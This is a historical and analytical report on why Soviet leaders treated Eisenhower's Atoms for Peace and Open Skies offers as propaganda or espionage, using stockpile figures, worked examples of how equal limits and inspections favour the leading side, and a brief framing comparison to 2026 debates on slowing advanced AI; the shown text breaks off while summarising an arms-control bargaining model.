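# Why offers from a leading power are dismissed as propaganda: Atoms for Peace, Open Skies and advanced AI

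## Background: offers from the stronger side and the nuclear balance of 1953 to 1955

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower made two public proposals to the Soviet Union, Atoms for Peace and Open Skies. Under Atoms for Peace, announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, the nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and other fissionable material (used in reactors and bombs) to an international agency for peaceful use. Under Open Skies, announced at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Much of the world applauded both proposals, but the Soviet government treated the first largely as propaganda and the second as a form of spying. It later joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Atoms for Peace, but it never took up Open Skies as Eisenhower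 had proposed it.

The Soviet refusals are puzzling because the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and its proposals would have had it give something up or let in inspectors, which the side that was behind might have been expected to welcome. In this report, the "leader" is the side that is ahead in the capability at issue, and the "rival" is the side that is behind. A similar problem arose in 2026, when Americans called for slowing the development of advanced artificial intelligence, a field in which the United States leads, and people in China had to judge how seriously to take such calls.

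### What "propaganda" can mean

The word "propaganda" blurs three questions about an offer: whether it is sincere, whether it is acceptable and whom it is meant to influence. An offer is sincere if the government making it would carry it out once the other side accepted. It is acceptable if the other side judges that accepting would leave it better off than refusing. It is a propaganda offer if the government makes it mainly for its effect on onlookers, such as neutral countries, allies or its own voters.

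A sincere offer can still be a bad deal for the side receiving it. Suppose Ruth and Sam farm neighbouring land above the same groundwater. Ruth has ten wells, while Sam has one and has started drilling another. At a village meeting, Ruth proposes that they both stop drilling for good and let each other walk the fields to check. She means it and would sign that evening. Sam would still do badly to accept, because he would have one well to her ten for the rest of his life. Neither his refusal nor her choice to make the offer in public is evidence that she was lying, although making it in public suggests that she also wanted the neighbours to think well of her.

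A Soviet official who called an American offer propaganda could have meant that Eisenhower would not carry it out, that it would hurt the Soviet Union if he did, or that it was really aimed at other countries, such as France and India. Each charge needs its own evidence. Internal American papers can help show whether Eisenhower was sincere. Whether the Soviet Union could accept an offer depends on the terms and on what each side had to begin with. Who drafted the offer and where it was announced indicate its intended audience.

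### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet demand to ban the bomb first

Soviet officials had already received one such offer in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had nine, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the American government, presented a plan for international control to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A new international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, license the rest, and send inspectors into any country to look for secret work. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Soviet officials objected to the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once inspection and control were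 working, and until then it would keep both the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require any country that had bombs to destroy them within three months, with arrangements for control to follow. "Ban first" remained the Soviet position for years. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from documents in Stalin's files. The charge had substance, since accepting the plan would have required Soviet scientists to stop work and open their laboratories at once in exchange for an American promise to disarm later. But the Soviet order was just as convenient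 for Moscow, because it would have removed the only atomic bombs in the world while leaving nobody able to check what was happening inside the Soviet Union.

The files also show that Soviet officials worried about how this looked. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, wrote to Molotov on 12 October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement. In November Stalin approved an added point calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though within the system of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This did not bring the sides together. At the end of the year ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council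 kept the plan from going further. Two years later, when Soviet diplomats had to respond to a scheme for production quotas, they were instructed to say that quotas were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

Better terms would probably not have changed the Soviet answer in 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. On the Wilson Center's reading, Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while presenting a coherent alternative. "Ban first" was therefore at least partly a propaganda offer, and the Soviet leaders who later heard Eisenhower had experience of making one.

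The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American nuclear monopoly. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) points out that American delegates kept promoting Baruch's plan although its technical basis had largely gone. In April 1952 the Truman administration asked a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to reconsider its approach. The panel reported in January 1953, as Eisenhower took office. It argued that atomic bombs would now decide a war only if one side could deliver them in considerable numbers, so negotiators could usefully aim for smaller stockpiles and bomber fleets even if they could not abolish the bomb. It also warned that the Soviets would probably reject any control that required intrusive inspection, as they had rejected Baruch's plan.

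### The balance of forces

US Department of Energy records list 1,169 American nuclear warheads for 1953 and 2,422 for 1955. No comparable Soviet record is public. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) includes a general warning that exact national counts are secret and that estimates rely on public information, historical records and occasional leaks.

Two American assessments from 1953 estimated that the Soviet Union had 120 nuclear bombs in mid-1953 and would have 300 by mid-1955. One is a report by a subcommittee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*. The other is the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through Mid-1955* (1953). The CIA's analysts thought the true number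 for a future date could be a third lower or twice as high, which gives a range of 200 to 600 for 1955. The later estimates in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* are 120 for 1953 and 200 for 1955, the bottom of that range.

| | 1953 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads (Department of Energy) | 1,169 | 2,422 |
| Soviet warheads, as American officials estimated in 1953 (State Department; CIA) | 120 | 300 |
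| Soviet warheads, later estimate (CNDP India) | 120 | 200 |
| Total American explosive power, in megatons (Department of Energy) | 73 | 2,880 |

The American lead in warheads was about ten to one when Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, and between eight and twelve to one when he proposed Open Skies. Warhead counts understate the change between the two dates, because by the second the United States was adding hydrogen bombs. The subcommittee assumed that a Soviet bomb had a yield of about 80 kilotons. At that yield, the whole Soviet stock of 1953 came to a little under 10 megatons, roughly an eighth of the American total. Even 300 such bombs in 1955 would have come to 24 megatons, less than a hundredth of the American total that year. These estimates are rough, and the Soviet Union did test a 1.6-megaton weapon in 1955, but American intelligence thought it unlikely that Soviet factories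 had begun producing weapons of that size before the end of the year.

The United States had an even larger lead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. By the end of 1953 the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, had 329 B-47 jet bombers, up from 62 a year earlier, and 185 of the much larger B-36s, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1953 -- The Emergence of the Strategic Air Command*. More than 500 tanker aircraft supported them. The command had ten overseas bases, and airfields from Greenland to North Africa put its bombers within striking distance of the Soviet heartland. Two years later it had 1,086 B-47s, fourteen overseas bases and its first 18 B-52s.

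The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States. Its long-range force consisted of about a thousand Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29 of the Second World War. The subcommittee judged that a stripped-down Tu-4 could reach any American target, but only on a one-way mission. Soviet crews also lacked combat experience and practice in long-distance navigation.

The Soviet force was still dangerous. The subcommittee considered a hypothetical surprise attack in mid-1953 in which bombers crossed the radar line at night and at low altitude. It estimated that American defences would shoot down only about 7 percent of them before they released their bombs. If the attackers aimed purely at killing people, casualties might reach 9 million, half of them deaths, though the subcommittee thought the real figure could be half as high. About 24 percent of the American aircraft able to carry atomic bombs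 would be lost or badly damaged. The rest could still deliver what the report called "heavy and devastating retaliatory blows", and the subcommittee thought Soviet air defences were unlikely to stop them.

Outsiders could also find out more about the United States than about the Soviet Union. The United States kept its war plans and the exact striking power of its bombers secret, but the U.S. Air Force history describes the build-up of a combat-ready bomber force as open knowledge, and Congress and the press argued over military budgets in public. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history of American intelligence on the Soviet Union, calls the Soviet state a "closed book". In 1953 the CIA's analysts had some evidence about three bombs that the Soviets had tested but no specific information about those in the stockpile. They had to estimate the stockpile from guesses about how much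 plutonium and uranium Soviet plants could make.

Secrecy let the weaker side look stronger than it was. At a Moscow air display in 1955, apparently the same ten Bison heavy bombers flew past more than once in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts inferred a fleet of up to 40. According to the CIA history, those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. American estimates remained too high for years. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US* (March 1956) noted that the Soviets had few heavy bombers in service and probably could not yet refuel them in flight, but still credited them with a first strike of about 600 aircraft. Secrecy also had a more direct military use, since a surprise attack depends on the other side not knowing where the bombers are. The subcommittee had written in 1953 that "surprise is the strongest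 weapon in the Soviet arsenal."

### The people

Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War and became president in January 1953, with John Foster Dulles as his secretary of state. Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and gave Eisenhower technical advice on the pool of fissionable material. C. D. Jackson, who had left as publisher of *Fortune* in 1952, became the president's adviser on psychological warfare and led the drafting that produced the Atoms for Peace speech. Nelson Rockefeller, an heir to the oil fortune and later vice-president, took over much of Jackson's role at the end of 1954 and played a large part in Open Skies.

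Stalin died in March 1953, nine months before the first offer, and his successors spent the next few years competing for his place. Molotov, who had condemned the Baruch Plan in 1946, was foreign minister again and handled the replies to both of Eisenhower's proposals. Nikita Khrushchev led the Communist Party from September 1953 and by 1955 was the most powerful man in the country, though not yet its head of government. Nikolai Bulganin held that post from February 1955 and formally headed the delegation at Geneva. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War, became defence minister that February. He and Eisenhower had worked together in occupied Germany in 1945 and liked each other.

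## How an equal contribution could favour the stronger side: Atoms for Peace

### What Eisenhower proposed

Eisenhower (1953) opened *Atoms for Peace Speech*, delivered to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, with an account of American strength. He said the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and held a stockpile many times as powerful as all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He claimed "a great quantitative advantage" over the Soviet Union, but said no such advantage could prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

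Eisenhower then proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, start giving part of their natural uranium and fissionable material to a new United Nations agency, and continue to do so. The agency would store and guard the material and work out how to allocate it to peaceful uses. He mentioned agriculture and medicine, but emphasised electricity for regions that were short of it. He expected the first contributions to be small and left the ratio between the American and Soviet shares to private talks. He said the plan would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles and could start without a worldwide system of inspection.

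Eisenhower did not propose to ban atomic weapons or limit their production, and no one would check how much material a country had kept back. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1953) described avoiding these contentious subjects as the whole point of the scheme, since countries could then take part without much faith in one another. American officials acknowledged the drawback in private. *Atomic Control Plan* (Bowie, 1953), a secret memorandum of 28 December from the head of the State Department's planning staff, noted that a pool need not affect the production of atomic material at all, and that the amount it took out of national hands "could well be only a very small part" of output and stocks.

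### The arithmetic of contributions

Whether a pool of this kind helps or hurts the weaker side depends largely on the ratio of the two sides' contributions, which Eisenhower left open. Suppose the leader has a stock of *a* and gives *x*, while the rival has *b* and gives *y*. The leader starts with *a*/*b* times as much as the rival and ends with (*a* − *x*)/(*b* − *y*) times as much. As long as the rival keeps something, the leader's relative lead grows whenever *x*/*y* is less than *a*/*b*. A leader with ten times the rival's stock therefore has to give at least ten times as much to keep its relative lead from growing.

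Here is what happens to a leader with 100 units and a rival with 10:

| Leader gives | Rival gives | Leader keeps | Rival keeps | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 17 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |

If the leader holds 100 units and its rival holds 10, equal gifts of 5 look fair and leave the difference at 90. But they take a twentieth of the leader's stock and half of the rival's, so the leader goes from having 10 times as much as its rival to having 19 times as much. If the leader gives 15 and the rival gives 5, the leader looks generous but still ends up with 17 times as much. This is called the freeze effect, in which limits that look equal preserve or widen an existing lead.

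The real stocks of 1953 were close to these proportions. Warhead counts are only a rough guide to fissionable material, but by that measure the American lead was about 10 to 1. If each government had given up enough material for 60 bombs, half the estimated Soviet stock, the lead would have risen to more than 18 to 1. To keep the ratio unchanged, the United States would have had to give up enough for nearly 600 bombs. The Soviet Union would also have taken longer to recover. At the growth rate American officials expected, it would have needed about eight months to replace the material for 60 bombs. The United States could have replaced the same amount in about five weeks at the rate it added warheads between 1953 and 1955.

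Even a contribution that kept the ratio steady might have been a bad deal for the Soviet Union, because some military capabilities depend on having enough bombs, regardless of how many the other side has. NSC 68, the Truman administration's 1950 strategy paper, put the danger point at 200 Soviet bombs. As NuclearPolicy101 explains, NSC 68 assumed that about half of them would reach their targets, enough to destroy the 100 largest American cities. It expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by mid-1954. Giving away half its stock in 1953 would have left the Soviet Union much further from that number. The United States could have halved its own stock and still had nearly five times as many bombs as the Soviet Union had before giving any away.

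The freeze effect is smaller when the pool is smaller. In the example above, gifts of a tenth of a unit each would raise the ratio only from 10:1 to about 10.1:1. A pool that small would not have harmed the Soviet Union, but it would have done nothing to slow the arms race.

### What American officials wrote privately

Eisenhower's advisers had seen the advantage of equal contributions before he made his speech. In *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, the historian John Krige quotes a planning suggestion from Spencer Weart's *Nuclear Fear*. The United States could donate an amount that it could manage from its stockpile "but which it would be difficult for the Soviets to match". Krige argues that the Soviets would seriously deplete their forces if they matched it and lose the contest for world opinion if they did not.

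Lewis Strauss was less sure that the idea would work. Soon after a large Soviet test in August, Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, had sent him the president's questions about the proposal. Strauss (1953) replied on 17 September, in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, that it deserved further study but was impractical for the time being because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production.

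Nobody can work out a proportionate contribution without knowing both stocks. The CIA's range for the 1955 Soviet stock was so wide that, to keep the ratio steady, the United States might have had to contribute anywhere from four to twelve times as much as the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators could have removed the uncertainty by disclosing their stock, but that would have shown the United States how far behind they were.

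Strauss also raised a more basic doubt. Hydrogen bombs need only a fraction of the fissionable material that atomic bombs of the same power do. He warned Eisenhower that once the Soviets had perfected them, the pool would do little to delay the day when they could devastate the United States. But he did have an answer to the fear that someone might seize the pooled material to make bombs. According to NuclearPolicy101, he proposed diluting it in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker's load to make one bomb.

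Eisenhower went ahead with the speech and set down his reasons in his diary two days later (Eisenhower, 1953, *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*). One was that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. He was right, since at the stocks of 1953 the United States would have gained on the Soviet Union at any ratio below nearly ten to one.

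The diary entry is strong evidence that the offer, on the terms Eisenhower had in mind, was a poor one for the Soviet Union. If anything, it also suggests that he was sincere, because the United States could gain this advantage only if both countries actually handed over their material. Dulles gave a similar reason in public three years later, when he told Congress that the chief attraction of Atoms for Peace, and of a later proposal to stop producing bomb material, was that they would help keep the Soviets from building a stockpile large enough for "a completely devastating attack".

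### The first Soviet replies

Communist broadcasters and newspapers reacted within two days but disagreed about what Eisenhower had done. The CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's UN Address* (1953) records Radio Moscow commentators calling the speech a "eulogy of a policy of force" and a threat of atomic war. An East Berlin broadcast quoted a comment that the speech meant the end of American atomic blackmail. *L'Humanité*, the French communist newspaper, called it a new version of the Baruch Plan. At the United Nations, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, returned to the older Soviet position that nobody could guarantee the peaceful use of atomic energy without an unconditional ban on atomic weapons.

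The charge that the speech was a threat had some basis in its opening, though Eisenhower described American retaliation against an attacker and did not threaten to strike first. The comparison with the Baruch Plan was mostly wrong, because the pool left each country's plants under its own control. Daniel Mayer, a French socialist who chaired the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, saw hope in this difference. But the comparison was closer to the truth than the newspaper's editors could have known, since Eisenhower and his staff privately called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor".

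In its formal reply on 21 December, the Soviet government agreed to confidential talks but proposed that the countries taking part also pledge unconditionally not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass extermination. It wanted the two governments to work towards a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by international control. As The Spectator noticed, the reply came close to making the ban a condition of joining the pool without quite doing so.

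The Soviet government was right that Eisenhower's proposal did not restrict the use of atomic weapons. Non-communists had noticed this too. French observers pointed out that the proposal included no ban or control body, and the *Manchester Guardian* warned that the agency would provide no new safeguard unless it had a monopoly of fissionable material.

The Soviet alternative, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons, was as lopsided as the American offer. Six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a defence policy that relied on nuclear weapons to save manpower and treated them like any other munitions, to be used if the situation required. The pledge would have ruled out the weapons in which the United States led without reducing either side's army, and nobody could have verified it before a war began. In a memorandum to C. D. Jackson ten days after the Soviet reply, *Eisenhower Questions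 Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, Eisenhower (1953) questioned disarmament that covered only atomic weapons and asked how it would affect the American strategic position.

The demand for a ban also served Soviet publicity. The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Soviet Propaganda* (1953) found that Radio Moscow rarely discussed atomic matters, devoting 101 of 112,040 commentaries to them in the eighteen months before August 1953. When it did discuss them, its favourite theme was that the West unreasonably opposed an immediate ban, and it said little about how to enforce one. The report judged that this simple message let Soviet broadcasters avoid the question of inspection. It also found that Moscow aimed routine items on atomic control at American listeners almost nine times as often as at any other audience.

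### The aide-memoire of April 1954

The two governments continued their exchange in private. On 19 March 1954 the State Department sent Moscow an outline of the proposed agency, and on 27 April the Soviet government answered with an aide-memoire, a diplomatic paper setting out its position. CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) includes most of the text as an attachment. In the aide-memoire, the Soviet government complained that Washington had ignored its December remarks, then gave its objections in more detail.

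It argued first that the pool was too small to matter. Countries would hand over a little of their material and go on turning most of it into bombs. Production was rising so fast that the gift would only appear to reduce the number of new weapons. This was a fair description. Bowie had written much the same in his secret memorandum four months earlier, and the American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960, according to Krige. The American contribution to the pool grew over the years from 100 kilograms of material to 40,000, but it did not hold back the build-up.

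The Soviet government also argued that peaceful reactors would produce material for bombs. Most natural uranium is of a kind that cannot sustain a nuclear explosion, but inside a reactor some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can. A country that receives a reactor to generate electricity can therefore extract bomb material from the used fuel if it has a suitable chemical plant. Molotov made this point to Dulles when they met in Geneva on 1 May.

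Molotov was right about the physics. NuclearPolicy101 says that Eisenhower and Strauss had planned how to protect the material in the pool but had not considered the plutonium that the agency's reactors would make. Bowie had seen part of the danger in December, when he warned that if power reactors became common, "substantial amounts of fissionable material" would be spread around the world, and that much would depend on how easily people could remove it. Later events also supported Molotov. NuclearPolicy101 lists India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea among the countries whose weapons efforts drew on the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology that followed.

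The Soviet government overstated its argument when it concluded that the pool would intensify the arms race between the existing nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union already had military reactors and did not need an international agency to obtain plutonium. The danger was that weapons would spread to other countries, and how serious that danger became would depend on what happened to the used fuel.

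Its remaining objection repeated the December complaint that the Americans were evading the question of the use of atomic weapons. An aggressor could accept the pool and still start an atomic war. That was true, but it would have been true of almost any modest first step, and Eisenhower had not claimed that the pool would prevent war.

The main objections in the aide-memoire do not include the freeze effect, although it was the best argument available to the weaker side. The Soviet government argued instead that the pool would take too little from both countries and that a ban was needed. These were safer subjects, at least in public, because complaining that equal contributions would take too much from the Soviet Union would have meant admitting that it had far fewer bombs.

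Soviet diplomats did make the argument when the United States later proposed a cutoff, an agreement to stop producing fissionable material for weapons. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that Eisenhower supported a cutoff in 1960 partly because it would preserve the American lead. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, asked why the United States should expect the Soviet Union to accept a cutoff when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer.

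A cutoff in production would also preserve the stronger side's advantage. If the leader has 100 units, the rival has 10, and each produces 10 more a year, after ten years they have 200 and 110, and the ratio has fallen from 10:1 to less than 2:1. If both stop today, it stays at 10:1. Burr concludes that the Soviet Union rejected a cutoff until it had caught up, and compares this with Pakistan, which later resisted a similar treaty because its stock lagged behind India's.

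### The article in *Pravda*

The Soviet government first rejected the pool in public on 29 May 1954, in an article in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The article followed the aide-memoire closely. *Pravda* called the plan a new step towards intensifying the atomic arms race and repeated that a ban had to come first. It also made a newer accusation, that the United States was preparing an "international atomic energy cartel" through which it would control atomic research in the capitalist countries.

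The cartel charge was exaggerated, but the worry behind it was reasonable. The United States had the most material to give away, and a country that depended on it for reactor fuel would have had reason to stay on good terms with Washington. But the charge was a poor argument for the Soviet Union to stay out, since that would have left the Americans with more control over the agency.

CIA analysts thought the article showed unease about this. Eisenhower had recently been considering whether to go ahead with a pool "without waiting for anyone", and the article seemed to them noticeably sensitive to that possibility. They also thought its tone suggested a fear that the Soviet Union would lose support abroad by rejecting the proposal. A second article, on 1 June, accused the American press of distorting the Soviet position. The analysts suspected that Moscow had timed its public refusal for the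 end of a World Peace Council meeting in Berlin, whose resolution against atomic weapons would help to obscure the refusal.

### Why the Soviet Union joined the agency

Less than four months later the Soviet government changed course. On 22 September 1954 Gromyko told the American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, in writing that the Soviet Union was willing to continue the discussions. Soviet scientists attended a United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, and the following spring Soviet diplomats joined diplomats from eleven other countries in Washington to draft a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency. An international conference approved the statute unanimously in October 1956, and the agency was established in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member.

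The historian David Holloway argues in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that Soviet leaders joined the agency to compete as well as to cooperate. On his account, they believed that membership would bring political influence and opportunities for scientific collaboration, and they did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world.

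Soviet actions in these years fit his explanation. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, reported that Soviet research lagged seriously in some areas of nuclear physics, partly because Soviet scientists had no contact with foreign colleagues. The Geneva conference gave them that contact. According to Krige, Soviet and American researchers discussed these subjects fairly openly there for the first time since the war, and each side had a chance to find out how far the other had got. Soviet leaders also had achievements to show, and in January 1955 they decided to tell the public about the design of their atomic power station.

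Two changes had made joining more attractive to the Soviet Union than it looked in December 1953. One was that the United States was now willing to build the agency with whoever would join. When the pool depended on Soviet consent, a refusal left things as they were, but now it would leave the Americans in charge of the agency. An offer can therefore become acceptable even if its terms have not improved, because refusing it has become worse.

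The terms had also changed, because the plan no longer included the part that might have taken weapons material from the Soviet Union. A later American progress report, published online by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, says that the Soviet Union never took up the idea of slowing the arms race by pooling such material. The report describes Soviet cooperation on peaceful uses as welcome, but says the two governments probably had different motives. The Soviet Union could therefore join without exposing itself to the freeze effect, so its entry does not show that the 1953 offer, with large equal contributions, would have been safe to accept.

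Soviet conduct in the negotiations also casts doubt on how much the spread of plutonium had worried Moscow. The chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving power reactors through the agency should give it their used fuel for safekeeping, which would have met much of Molotov's objection. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries opposed him. Holloway describes Soviet support for India's resistance to safeguards as part of the broader effort to shape the agency. Washington then told Wadsworth to give way. Eisenhower did not want to put the agency at risk, and he doubted that nuclear power would become economical within the next decade.

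## How equal inspection could expose the weaker side: Open Skies

Eisenhower made his second offer on 21 July 1955 in Geneva, where he was meeting the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. This time he asked the Soviet government to share information instead of uranium.

### The terms

The plan came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller had convened. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then let the other fly over its territory, take as many photographs as it wanted and take them home to study. Eisenhower wanted to begin immediately, and said this would guard against a great surprise attack.

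The proposal did not limit or reduce any weapons. Eisenhower said the United States would cut its forces along with other countries once an inspection system had proved effective, and only as far as inspectors could check the cuts. He argued that many earlier disarmament plans had called for more than anyone could verify. He said American scientists had found no form of inspection that could confirm a country had got rid of its nuclear weapons.

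American diplomats supplied the details at the end of August, in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. As Boulden (1990) describes in *Open Skies*, each country would report the strength, command structure and position of all its major land, sea and air units, and list its military factories and installations. The two governments would exchange similar kinds of information at the same time. Each would fly its own aircraft over the other's territory, with a representative of the host country on board. Observers on the ground would check the reports. In May the Soviet Union had proposed ground posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, and the Americans now included them in their plan.

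### The conversation at the buffet

Bulganin, who was chairing the session on 21 July, gave the proposal a friendly reply, and Eisenhower briefly thought the Soviet refusal to allow useful inspection might be weakening. Khrushchev told him otherwise at the delegations' buffet at six that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative".

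Khrushchev said the plan would help neither disarmament nor security, and would only let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He thought the right way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, whereas Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were and even allowed for an increase. But he was polite throughout and said he was convinced that the president was sincere. Marshal Zhukov joined the group and said that, as a military man, he agreed with Khrushchev.

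Eisenhower then appealed to Zhukov's experience. During the war, he said, Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each side that the other was not about to attack. The same photographs could reassure a government that expected peace or help one that expected war choose bombing targets.

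Eisenhower later remembered the conversation as harsher. He wrote in his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, that Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a "bald espionage plot against the USSR". In Bohlen's memorandum, Khrushchev speaks of both sides gathering intelligence. The memorandum is probably the better evidence because Bohlen wrote it at the time, though it is a short American summary. Khrushchev may have called his host sincere out of courtesy, as a guest at a reception, but he was frank about everything else and did not need to volunteer the compliment.

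If he meant it, further proof of Eisenhower's good faith would not have changed his answer, because he objected to what the plan would do if both countries carried it out. The American air force would still have its photographs of the Soviet Union after a trustworthy president left office.

### Bulganin's objections and the American replies

In early August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not give the expected results because both countries were so large that anyone could hide anything in them. This objection and the charge of spying could both be true, even though cameras that found nothing would be of little use to spies, because airfields are much harder to hide than stores of bombs. The photographs might have shown the Americans where to strike without showing them whether the Soviet Union was keeping a disarmament agreement.

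Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955), a newsletter published a week later, quotes him as having no objection "in principle" to exchanging information. But he argued that photographs and military data would matter only if the two sides also agreed to reduce armaments and took steps to prohibit atomic weapons.

Bulganin also complained that the plan left out forces outside the two countries. This was a serious gap, because Soviet crews photographing the United States would have missed the bombers at its overseas bases, which were the closest to Soviet cities. He also asked whether America's allies would let foreign aircraft photograph their territory.

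The United States met much of this objection within three weeks. On 7 October it proposed extending the inspections to other countries, which would have covered its overseas bases. Four days later, Eisenhower (1955) said in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that he could also accept the Soviet idea of inspection teams at key points. Leaving out the bases was a real fault in the July terms, but the Soviet government still refused after the United States corrected it.

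The objection about disarmament remained. In November Molotov said the Soviet Union would consider aerial photography in the final stage of reducing armaments and banning atomic weapons. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, with the Soviet bloc against, to give Open Skies priority. Khrushchev attacked the plan in a speech at the end of the month.

Both governments considered smaller versions. In October, the National Security Council (1955) discussed a trial zone one or two hundred miles wide, but Dulles worried that Moscow would accept the small zone to avoid the large one. In November 1956 the Soviet Union offered to allow aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the line between East and West in Europe, according to the press report *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*. Measured from the border between the two Germanies, that zone reached roughly to the Soviet frontier,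 so American aircraft could have watched the armies facing each other in Europe but not the bomber bases in the Soviet interior. No general agreement followed until the Open Skies treaty of 1992.

### The exposure effect

Equal inspection reveals more about a country that has hidden more. This exposure effect is most dangerous when that country is also weaker, because secrecy may be protecting the few forces it has.

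Suppose a rival has 20 bomber airfields and the leader knows where 8 of them are. The leader attacks those 8 and destroys 90 percent of them. On average, 0.8 of the known airfields and all 12 hidden ones survive, which leaves the rival with 12.8. If inspection reveals all 20, an attack on all of them with the same success rate leaves only 2.

Now suppose the leader also has 20 airfields, but it is an open country and the rival already knows where 18 are. Even if the rival could attack just as effectively, inspection would change much less for the leader:

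| | Airfields | Known before inspection | Average survivors before inspection | Average survivors after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 20 | 8 | 12.8 | 2 |
| Leader | 20 | 18 | 3.8 | 2 |

If a country has *N* airfields, its enemy knows about *K* of them and an attack destroys a share *p* of the known ones, an average of *N* − *pK* airfields survive. Full inspection therefore lowers that average by *p*(*N* − *K*). In this example, the reduction is 10.8 airfields for the rival and 1.8 for the leader, although the rules are the same for both.

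The averages understate the change for the rival. Before inspection, the rival can count on at least 12 of its airfields surviving, because the leader does not know where to aim. After inspection, the chance that none survive is about 12 percent, if each attack succeeds or fails independently. A government that relies on retaliation to deter an attack would worry about that chance as well as the average.

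The leader can also make more use of what it learns. The United States had the larger force, so it had more to gain from a longer list of targets. Soviet planners already knew of more American targets than they could reach.

Some Americans saw the problem at once. The Federation of American Scientists thought there was general agreement that the United States would gain much more than the Soviet Union from aerial inspection, because the location and size of most American installations were already well known. A *Washington Post* correspondent compared the proposal to a request for a "map of bomber targets" in the Soviet Union.

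### Coe and Vaynman's model

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Weapons are expensive, so two hostile countries should both prefer a settlement that gives each what it would have got by arming and saves them the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why such settlements are rare, is not enough, because sufficient inspection would expose any cheating. They therefore try to explain why countries refuse to be inspected.

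In their model, a leader and a rival bargain repeatedly over something they both want. In each period the leader can make an offer, attack, or start an arms race. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. Monitoring makes this easier to detect, but it may also help the leader in a conflict.

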